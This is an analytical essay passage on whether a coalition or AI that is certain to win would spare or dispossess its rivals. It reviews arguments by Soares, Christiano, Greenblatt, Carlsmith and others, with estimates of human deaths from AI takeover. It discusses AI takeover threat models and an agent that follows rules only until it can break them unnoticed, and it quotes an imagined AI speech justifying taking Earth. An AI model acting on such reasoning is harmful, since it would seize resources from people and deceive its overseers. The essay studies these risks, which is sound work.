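The pessimistic conclusion depends on two claims: that people would still have different values after reflection, and that even small differences would lead them to pursue outcomes that are almost worthless to one another. The argument about extreme searches is meant to show the second, but Carlsmith says it would have to explain much better when and why two sets of values stop agreeing. He cites Katja Grace's comparison with faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but machines that learn to draw faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Similarly, people and machines may not tend to make the mistakes that would ruin everything.

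Carlsmith thinks a great many people, given total power, would produce a future far better than paperclips. He doesn't accept the argument's implication that a person should trust nobody. If any difference in values were fatal, a person should want to rule alone, and to take power before reading a book or falling in love slightly changed his own values.

A commenter on the essay points out that population growth also adds people whose values differ from one's own. Few of us would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of the power. This is a good reason not to treat everyone with different values as a threat. It is less reassuring about the distant future, because other people benefit us now partly through their work and ideas, which we may not need then.

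People's selfish wants also conflict, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. One hope is that such wants will saturate, meaning that people will satisfy them fully and then spend what is left on impartial aims. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that needs evidence. He adds that if saturation would make people safe with great power, developers could try to give AIs values that saturate. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal for risk-averse AIs is an attempt to do that.

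### What people want after everything else is satisfied

Saturation could also make people more acquisitive. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that as people become vastly richer, they will spend almost all their extra resources on whichever of their preferences has the most slowly diminishing returns. Even a weak preference will eventually dominate their spending if it is linear in resources and the others aren't.

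Suppose the value a northern ruler gets from comfort is the natural logarithm of the number of plots he uses for it, and each plot he gives to shrines adds a thousandth of a unit of value. He will use his first 1,000 plots for comfort and give the rest to shrines, because beyond 1,000 plots another plot adds more value as a shrine than as comfort. With 50 plots he builds no shrines, and his neighbours may never learn that he wants any. With a million plots he gives 99.9% of them to shrines.

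This changes when he would attack. In today's valley, where peace leaves him with 50 plots, victory with 90 and defeat with 5, his break-even probability is 0.80, the same as for anyone who values plots logarithmically. If all three figures are 10,000 times larger, it falls to 0.53, the same as for someone who values them linearly. Abundance removes the caution that came from needing his plots for comfort, though his values stay the same.

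People whose wants can be fully met may also end up owning less. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who care as much about the far future as about today will tend to save more, so their share of all wealth will grow. People who mainly want comfort could sell their claims to distant galaxies at a low price to those who want as many galaxies as possible.

The wants that survive reflection could still be selfish. Someone may want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires, who together have about $16 trillion, could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital if they earned 5% on it. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that amount. Their fortunes are tiny by cosmic standards, but the comparison gives little evidence that great wealth makes people generous.

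The conclusion depends on people having some linear want to begin with. The ruler in the example would remain cautious if he valued shrines logarithmically too. People may also refuse to act on what they would want after full reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present who suspects that after countless years of reflection he would spend the money on strangers. He might well buy the present anyway, and a person can likewise decline to become an agent that wants every galaxy without needing a theory to justify it.

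### When two linear views can trade

Giving one group the Milky Way and the other everything else works because the first group is nearly satisfied by a single galaxy. Two groups with linear values, who value each additional galaxy as much as the last, can't divide space so easily.

Two groups that want different things could still gain by pooling their resources if the same resources served both. Suppose one group values bliss and the other wisdom, and each has one galaxy. If they fill both galaxies with people who are blissful and wise, and each group thinks this mixture is 90% as good as its own ideal, each gets 1.8 galaxies' worth of value instead of 1. If each thinks the mixture is only 40% as good, each gets 0.8 and would do better apart. Even a perfect mixture would only double the value that each of two equal groups gets. Multiplying it by 100 would take at least 100 such groups and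 something nearly ideal for all of them, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* says is unlikely to exist.

People with very similar values may be the worst trading partners. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie might worship in Claudia's forest, but no ceremony will honour both her god and Bob's. If North and South both came to care only about shrines, they might have less to offer each other than they did when South only wanted to farm.

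People who bargain while they are still fairly poor care a great deal about securing a comfortable life, and a deal can easily give all of them that. Once they are rich, they bargain only over wants that can never be fully satisfied. This gives North and South another reason to agree on a division before the valley grows.

### Easygoers, bodhisattvas and rivals

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model to ask how many people should hold power for the future to go well. In the model, most people with power are easygoers, who want a good society in the Milky Way and don't much mind what happens beyond it. A few are bodhisattvas, a Buddhist term for people devoted to the good of others, who want to fill the universe with flourishing lives of many kinds. A few others are rivals, who have equally boundless aims, such as keeping space empty or filling it with copies of themselves.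 The same resources can't serve both their aims and the bodhisattvas'.

If someone auctions off all of space, the easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split those. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, the bodhisattvas get B/(R + B) of the distant galaxies, and the model treats that fraction as the value of the future. With one bodhisattva and three rivals, that value is a quarter.

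When few people hold power, there may be no bodhisattva among them. If a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals, the expected value with N people in power is p/(p + q) times the chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva or a rival. In the table, p and q are each 1 in 10,000. The last column adds destroyers, people who would ruin everything for everyone if they held any power, at 1 in 100,000.

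| People in power | Expected value | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |

Adding people to the group in power helps until the group almost certainly includes someone who cares about distant galaxies. Beyond that point, adding more makes no difference, or does harm if some people are destroyers. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could ruin everything, and puts the best number of people in power at roughly 10,000 to a million. It admits that its inputs are little more than guesses. For example, its estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. The model also assumes that the people in power differ as much as people picked at random, but a hundred conspirators from one laboratory might have only a few sets of values between them.

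Few people have a resource motive to fight, because easygoers gain nothing from seizing distant galaxies. Even a large population could have just a handful of members with a reason to seize them, but that reason would be strong. If one bodhisattva and one rival each held half the distant galaxies, either could double their holdings by getting rid of the other. The number of easygoers may also shrink over time, as the example of the ruler with his shrines suggests. Forethought accepts that people may become hungrier for resources once their other wants are met, or once technology offers new ways to enjoy them. If more than a tenth of those in power were rivals, a few bodhisattvas among them would do little good.

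### Paying together for what everyone wants a little

A different kind of trade works even if everyone has linear values. The economist Milton Friedman observed in 1962 that someone distressed by poverty benefits when it is relieved, whoever pays. People might therefore all be willing to give if they knew everyone else would. Forethought uses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's term "moral public good" for a good of this kind, which many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally.

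Suppose each of N people owns one galaxy and values the outcome at

x + m × y

Here x is the number of galaxies he uses for something only he wants, such as simulated copies of himself, and y is the total number that everybody uses for a shared aim, such as happy societies. He values a galaxy used for the shared aim m times as much as a galaxy of his own copies. If m is below 1, he does better on his own by making copies. But if all N people agree to put one galaxy each toward the shared aim, each gives up one galaxy of copies and gets the equivalent of m × N, so he does at least as well under the deal when N is at least 1/m.

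If a million people take part and m is one thousandth, each gets 1,000 from the deal instead of 1. Each is as selfish as before and still values his own copies a thousand times as much, but in exchange for his one galaxy he now gets a million galaxies' worth of the thing he values slightly. Forethought guesses that m is between one millionth and 1, so some of these deals would need a million participants.

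In a more detailed example, 10 billion people have $10,000 each and also want ordinary comforts, which have diminishing returns. They value copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared aim. Without a deal, each person spends $400 on comforts and $9,600 on copies, while with a deal, each spends $100 on comforts and $9,900 on the shared aim.

The deal looks much better than living separately, but someone might still prefer conquest. In the example with a million galaxies, someone who seized them all could fill them with copies of himself, which he would value at 1,000,000. The deal is worth 1,000 to him. If a failed attack would end the deal and leave him with nothing, he would break even by attacking with a 1,000/1,000,000 chance of success, or one in a thousand. In general, this break-even probability equals m. An attacker whose strength matched his one galaxy would have only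 about one chance in a million, so he would do better to keep the deal. A person who controlled the most capable AI might have a far better chance.

The restraint disappears if the others would keep the deal going without him. If he attacked and lost, they would take his galaxy and use it for happy societies, which he values just as much when someone else creates them. By the formula he would lose nothing, even if they killed him, so any chance of winning would justify the attack. Real people care about staying alive, so the formula exaggerates their willingness to attack. Still, a shared good gives an attacker no reason to hold back if nobody can withhold it from him.

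Free-riding is a milder form of the same problem, since each person would like the others to fund the shared aim while he makes copies. Forethought finds that this is surprisingly hard to prevent with voluntary contracts, even between people with superintelligent advisers. Someone might even change his own values to stop wanting the shared good, so that he wouldn't have to pay for it. Taxes solve this, but they require a government that everyone has to obey.

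A shared aim can also unite one group against another. Suppose a billion of the world's 10 billion people belong to one nation, and each member values spending on that nation at 0.01 and spending on humanity at 0.0001. A deal among the nationalists multiplies 0.01 by a billion, which gives 10 million. A deal among everyone multiplies 0.0001 by 10 billion, which gives only 1 million. The nationalists will therefore prefer their own deal, and they will have a common use for any galaxy they can take from outsiders.

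All this assumes that people respond to what their money achieves. Forethought notes that today people rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that a charity does far more good than they thought. If they always gave a fixed fraction of their income to shared aims, a deal would not change their spending.

### From disagreement to killing

People's extrapolated volitions could conflict even if they didn't compete for resources. A northerner may want everyone in the valley to worship his god, and South could satisfy him by praying differently, without giving up any land. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with a much nastier case. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and the suffering they would cause is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If failed negotiations meant that one person chosen at random would rule,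 everyone else would face a 99% chance of a good future, worth 1, and a 1% chance of suffering, worth −100. That averages just below zero, so they would hand over every resource to be spared. More wealth wouldn't solve this, because these people want the suffering itself.

Conflict over resources need not give anyone a reason to kill. Believers in hedonium-1 and hedonium-2 want the same galaxies, but if they are equally strong and war is destructive, both do better by splitting the galaxies equally than by fighting. Carlsmith points out that people have never needed to want the same universe in order to live together. Laws and other people's power to resist mean that most of us never have to find out what our neighbours would do as absolute rulers.

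If one side became much stronger, caring about welfare might not keep it from attacking. Killing 8 billion people would be a terrible loss to anyone who values happy lives, but to someone who counts every life equally and adds them up, the loss is tiny beside the 10³⁵ lives that Bostrom and colleagues think the reachable universe could support. A believer in hedonium-1 who reasoned this way could kill everyone now alive for a very small increase in his share of the galaxies. He would need some other reason not to, such as a rule against killing that he still accepted after reflection, or fear of retaliation.

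MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether deep disagreement about values should lead people to seek power for themselves. If nobody's values converge, someone with a billionth of all power who increased it a hundredfold would gain about a millionth of what he could achieve by ruling everything. If a fair share of humans, AIs and even aliens come to agree, MacAskill and Moorhouse think he could probably do more good by helping humanity survive or by improving the future that everyone shares. They conclude that most people, even those who are unsure, should act as if values will converge.

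That is sound advice for someone with a billionth of the world's power, but MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously. A coalition with a decisive lead in AI might be able to do that.

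## Would a coalition certain to win leave its rivals alive?

Suppose North is sure to beat South, it would lose almost nothing in the war, and nobody else could punish it. Its chance of winning is then above any break-even probability, so risk is no reason for it to hold back. It will spare the southerners only if it values their survival, or something they provide, more than what it would gain by taking what they have left.

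That gain is u(all) − u(own share), where u is the value North puts on a holding. If the whole valley counts as 1 and North already has 99% of it, taking the rest adds 0.01 on a linear scale and ln(100/99), which is also about 0.01, on a logarithmic scale. The curvature of u makes a large difference when half the valley is at stake, but hardly any when only one plot is. North's decision then depends on how small the last share is and whether North would give up that much to keep the southerners alive.

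Advanced technology could make the share of resources needed to spare rivals far smaller. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* puts the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth at about one part in 2.2 billion. A coalition that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for Earth would lose only that fraction of the energy. If the full output could power the construction of 2.2 billion shrines, the coalition would build one fewer. Sparing everyone on Earth can therefore require giving up very little, even for a coalition that values each additional unit of resources as much as the last.

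Even if sparing its rivals would take only a tiny share of a coalition's resources, the coalition would still have to want to spare them. Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but his wealth alone wouldn't make him want to.

Some readers of the essay objected that Arnault does give to charity, and that people would only be asking to keep something they already have. Another reader answered with an imaginary speech in which a future AI says that if it gave humans an Earth, all its other predecessors would want one too. The AI adds that humans drove countless harmless species to extinction and mostly set aside land for nature when they gave up little by doing so. The number of claimants does matter, since nobody can give a billionth of their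 wealth to every possible cause. But people already live on Earth, so the speech is a weaker answer to their request to be left alone than it would be to a request for a gift.

### Why an indifferent winner would kill

*But why would the AI kill us?*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, considers a superintelligent AI that neither likes nor dislikes people. Soares argues that such an AI can mine the asteroids and still use Earth's resources, in reply to people who expect it to leave Earth alone. He says it will use Earth's living things for fuel as long as they yield more energy than it takes to collect them.

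Soares estimates from memory that burning a square metre of living matter releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, all life on Earth holds less energy than the Sun gives out in a thousandth of a second. The fuel would be useful mainly as an early boost, which he thinks might let the AI reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them away.

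Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. Being useful would protect people only for a while. People keep cows partly because they can't yet turn a cow's atoms into anything better than a cow. They kept far fewer horses once they had cars, and many of the remaining horses are alive because someone likes them. An AI that could rearrange a person into a better trading partner would have no economic reason to keep the person.

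None of this requires hostile goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, each person has a reason to take the other's energy. Grace also notes that someone whose goal is easy to satisfy, or who cares only about the near future, doesn't need to control everything. An indifferent North that wanted only 50 plots would have no use for South's, though it might still attack out of fear.

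Soares's conclusion follows for a coalition that always wants more and is indifferent to its rivals. If North places no value on South's survival, any gain is enough reason to attack, even one part in 2.2 billion.

### Would a little kindness be enough?

Paul Christiano replied to Soares in the comments on the essay. He guessed that killing everyone would bring an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against people would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano thought it hard to be confident that an AI would care less about the civilisation that made it than people care about such things.

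He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was a war between powerful AIs, in which each needed to grow quickly or take resources from people. A weaker AI might also kill people because it couldn't be sure of controlling them.

Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI that didn't care about people at all. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values. He also doubts that an AI that cared slightly would keep people as they are. People who wanted to preserve nature might still change it a great deal, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that cared about something like humans might likewise replace them with an improved version, which Soares counts as killing them.

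There is a serious problem with the argument that a winning coalition would spare its rivals because keeping them alive takes few resources. The sunlight that keeps 8 billion people alive might run far more minds on computers, and an AI that liked happy minds in general would prefer to use it for those. Its kindness would protect the people who exist now only if it were directed at them in particular.

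In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AIs took over. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, since they might care a little themselves or expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for it. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%. Including the other ways people could die, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survived, he expects about 35% of people would die, so the expected toll is about half of everyone now alive.

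Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes, and the figures depend heavily on the first guess. One commenter puts the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there is little evidence for either side's estimates. More usefully, both sides agree that indifference would be fatal and that a modest amount of the right kind of care would prevent most deaths from industrial growth.

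A coalition might not act on its preferences about its rivals. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny aims that need few resources and have little to do with their main work, so a coalition could fail to save people it would have preferred to save. Grace notes that most things with goals don't pursue every opportunity to advance them, so a coalition could also fail to kill people it would gain from killing.

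### What the simple fraction leaves out

The figure of one part in 2.2 billion applies to a coalition that has already built its collectors around the Sun. Before then, its mines, factories and launch sites are on Earth. If North holds half of Earth and its industry doubles every year, seizing the other half puts it one year ahead.

Machines also turn almost all the energy they use into heat. Extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7°C, and 10% would warm it by about 7°C, before allowing for melting ice and other feedbacks. People now use roughly a sixtieth of that 1%. If their energy use doubled every year, it would reach 1% in about six years and 10% about three years later. To keep Earth habitable, a fast-growing coalition would have to slow down or move its industry into space sooner than was convenient. Christiano thinks this kind of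 damage is more likely to kill people than a shell around the Sun.

The main drawback of sparing people is therefore delay. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because so little matter in the universe moves out of reach in that time, the AIs would lose well under a billionth of what they could eventually use. The loss would be even smaller if they boiled the oceans and kept people in shelters, or copied people's minds onto computers, which might reduce it to a trillionth.

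Delay would matter more to an impatient coalition. If North cares half as much about anything that happens a year later, a one-month delay reduces the value of everything it hopes for by 5.6%. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would gain less from taking over and would be more willing to accept a deal.

A race has a similar effect. Suppose North and a third coalition, West, start level and double their holdings in space every year until nothing is left to claim. If North alone pauses for a month to protect the people on Earth, its final share falls from 50% to about 48.6%. That loss of 1.4 percentage points is about 14 million times as large as a billionth. If both pause, neither loses any of its share. The southerners' survival could then depend on whether North and West can trust each other, even though both would like to spare them.

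Survivors might also become rivals, and Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than building a monitoring system that clever people could never defeat. Carl Shulman disagrees, arguing that a society of superintelligent AIs could assign several AI police officers to each person, and that this would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. Shulman's answer seems right for a coalition that has already won completely. Before then, policing is less reliable and the temptation to kill is greater. Greenblatt expects a takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, even if the later growth of industry doesn't cause extinction.

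### When the winners are human

Human coalitions are rarely indifferent in Soares's sense. Most people would give up a billionth of their wealth to keep 8 billion others alive, and many would give up much more. Human winners would also need breathable air and a cool planet, at least until they could live elsewhere, so they would have a selfish reason not to boil the oceans.

The other arguments apply to people at least as well as to AIs. Rulers want results within their own lifetimes, rival states race each other, and winners fear the children of those they defeated. People can also hate their victims, and would still hate them even if sparing them took very little sunlight. Concern for others can be real but narrow, as it is for the many people who pay to protect wild animals but eat meat from factory farms.

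Concern for others could even be a reason to kill rivals, as it would be for a believer in hedonium-1 who simply added up lives. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that a billionth of the reachable universe could support 10²⁶ lives, so sparing South would mean giving up a tiny share of the possible lives but still an enormous number. The believer would spare the southerners only if he thought killing them was wrong even when it led to more happy people.

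### Boundaries for people who want different things

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith defends a view of this kind. Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. Carlsmith points out that it has a lot in common with a strict utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with pleasure, since both could get more of what they want by using the atoms in a human body for something else.

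Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean giving some direct weight to what others want. If a powerful visitor wakes up among aliens who don't want to die, their wish is itself a reason for him not to kill them, whatever he thinks of their way of life. That reason isn't always decisive. Carlsmith rejects simply satisfying everyone's preferences, partly because some people are sadists. But he thinks nice agents would leave others alive and also help them in ways that take few resources.

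He also relies on boundaries, such as those around a person's body, home or country. To show how they work, he imagines a group of law-abiding people who most like to spend their money on making paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but they have no more right to stop it than to stop someone collecting stamps. He then supposes that the paperclip-makers are so talented and hard-working that they fairly acquire most of the world's power. They never rob or harm anyone, and everyone else keeps a home that is lavish by today's standards, but most of the galaxies become paperclips.

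Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he distinguishes it sharply from murder or theft, because the distant galaxies never belonged to the people who lost the competition for them. In the valley, he would judge North much more harshly for driving the southerners off their 50 plots than for building more than South on empty land beyond the hills. A coalition may defend itself against an attacker and compete for unclaimed land, but neither permission allows it to attack a peaceful neighbour on the grounds that it would use the neighbour's land better.

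His view has obvious gaps, some of which he lists. It needs a theory of when something becomes someone's property and how much the rich owe in tax. It also needs an account of which harms justify interference, since nobody should be free to torture a child, or a conscious computer program, in his own home. One commenter worries that someone could claim a great deal of space by mass-producing the simplest creature that had protected boundaries.

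Steven Byrnes raises a different worry in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay. An agent that cares only about the distant future can follow the rules while it needs a good reputation, then break them once it can get away with it. Other things being equal, it will shape the future more than an agent that sincerely respects boundaries. That is why sincerity matters so much when victory is certain. In Yudkowsky's world, as Carlsmith describes it, only force and ethics can make a boundary hold, so if South has no force left, it has to rely on North's ethics.

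### Keeping resources until we know what is right

Carlsmith suggests that tolerance should extend to sharing power. Yudkowsky proposes that a very advanced AI carry out what all of humanity would want on reflection. Carlsmith argues that if the world already contained AIs whose interests mattered morally, the reasons for including every human in this proposal would also be reasons for including those AIs, even if they wanted different things than humans do.

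Wei Dai objects that this could give away too much too soon. He imagines that our descendants study moral philosophy for millions of years and discover what is right, but by then control only a small part of the universe because they handed the rest to AIs with other values. If they had kept the resources, they could still have shared them later, an advantage economists call option value.

Carlsmith answers that the programmers who built the AI could use the same argument against everyone else. They could first give power only to themselves, then share it later if they concluded that they should. Any group that trusts its own future judgement more than other people's could reason this way.

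Wei Dai sees two differences. Other people wouldn't trust the programmers to reflect well or to share afterwards, so excluding them would invite conflict. The programmers should also distrust themselves, because small groups that try to work out morality alone tend to become overconfident or get stuck. He thinks humanity as a whole may be the only group that has shown it can make lasting progress in philosophy. When another commenter suggested that the programmers could still defer to others later, he replied that they might no longer want to, and that if they were sure they would, they might as well defer from the start.

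Only the second difference would restrain a coalition that was certain to win, because it would have no conflict to fear. That still gives North a good reason to keep the southerners alive. If it spares them and later decides that was a mistake, it can change course, but it can't bring back people it has killed. Their disagreement might also help North find its mistakes. North has much less reason to leave them their land, since it could take the land now and return it if it changed its mind.

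### Would a small group kill everyone else?

YonatanK (2025), in *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, asked for serious discussion of the danger that a few people with an obedient AI would deliberately wipe out the rest of humanity. In the most detailed reply, Mitchell Porter distinguished nihilists, who would want humanity gone, perhaps to save other species, from egoists, who would want to live well in an emptier world. YonatanK answered that one person could be both, because a healthy environment is also part of a good life.

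Porter thinks war or genocide with the help of AI is more likely than a clique killing everyone else. In his view, the leaders of great powers can contemplate terrible acts but rarely want to exterminate humanity. If one of them gained overwhelming power, he expects that leader would permanently strip every other nation of high technology, even if this left their people living like peasants. Disarming rivals would give the winner most of the safety it needs and would be less immoral than killing them. Porter also thinks any such leader would have little time to act before the AI itself was in charge.

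The expectation that a winning coalition would spare its rivals is a judgement about its character, and history only partly supports it. Most conquerors have wanted subjects, but Germany's 1941 plans for the Soviet Union accepted that tens of millions would starve. The main practical reason conquerors had for keeping people alive was their work, which a ruler with robots would not need.

Seth Herd, who also replied to YonatanK, thinks the danger is neglected but doubts that it would mean the end of humanity. He thinks someone who killed almost everyone would probably rebuild civilisation to his own vision, and that the new world might well contain more joy than suffering. Herd still calls this a catastrophe, and his scenario shows that the distant future could be good even if almost everyone alive now were killed.

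### Would a secure ruler be generous?

Herd (2026, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*) argues that one person in full control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would probably rule well. Past rulers were cruel, he says, mostly because they feared rivals, wanted wealth that only other people's labour could provide, or believed bad information. In one case of bad information, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years.

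A ruler with a loyal ASI would have no rivals to fear, and his adviser would know the truth. He could make everyone richer than a king at almost no cost to himself. Herd thinks that most people have more empathy than sadism, and that centuries of safety and honest criticism would improve them. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%. He would prefer that nobody build such an AI until we have better plans, but he thinks that giving many people their own would be more dangerous, because any of them could use it to invent new weapons.

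The argument about resources is convincing, because sparing rivals would take only a small share of what the winner had, just as leaving Earth its sunlight would take only a small share of the Sun's output. The argument about character is much weaker. One commenter objects that people who harm others for a small profit are the people we call bad, and that removing the profit doesn't give them a conscience. Herd replies that a ruler needs only a little more goodwill than ill will. But a ruler with a little goodwill who needed no one might prefer to create new companions who admired him. He might also tell the AI to flatter him. Herd thinks this unlikely, because the ruler would remember having asked, though Herd admits that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers.

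Herd's own figures still give cause for alarm. If the chance of a very bad outcome is 10%, the gamble is worth nothing on average when that outcome is nine times as bad as a good one is good. At 1%, it would have to be 99 times as bad. Herd also believes that competition for power makes people worse and favours the ruthless. If many coalitions came to think sole control was safe, more of them might compete for it, and the winner would have just been through the kind of competition that Herd blames for past cruelty.

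### Alive but dispossessed

A winning coalition would give up far less by sparing its rivals' lives than by giving them a fair share. Sparing them could mean leaving Earth its sunlight, which is one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If South's fair share were half of that output, a coalition that valued resources linearly would give up about 1.1 billion times as much by providing it. Slight kindness could easily be enough for the coalition to spare its rivals, but nowhere near enough for it to give them half. Only a winner whose wants could be satisfied, or who cared a great deal about fairness, would readily do both.

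Herd acknowledges the gap when he says that his ruler wouldn't need to mistreat anyone, unless denying people equal shares of the galaxies counts as mistreatment. Greenblatt also stresses that people who survived an AI takeover would still have lost control of their future. Under Carlsmith's boundaries, the southerners would keep their 50 plots as well as their lives, but they would have no claim to the empty land that North reaches first.

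Formal ownership might not protect the weaker side for long. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* asks how anyone could respect the property rights of dogs, which can't tell a fair trade from a swindle. People trading with a superintelligence, or with a coalition advised by one, might be in much the same position. The commenter suggests a guaranteed income, so that nobody's losses would be permanent.

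A winner can also stop killing long after it has taken what it wanted. The Native Californians who survived the gold rush had lost most of their land.
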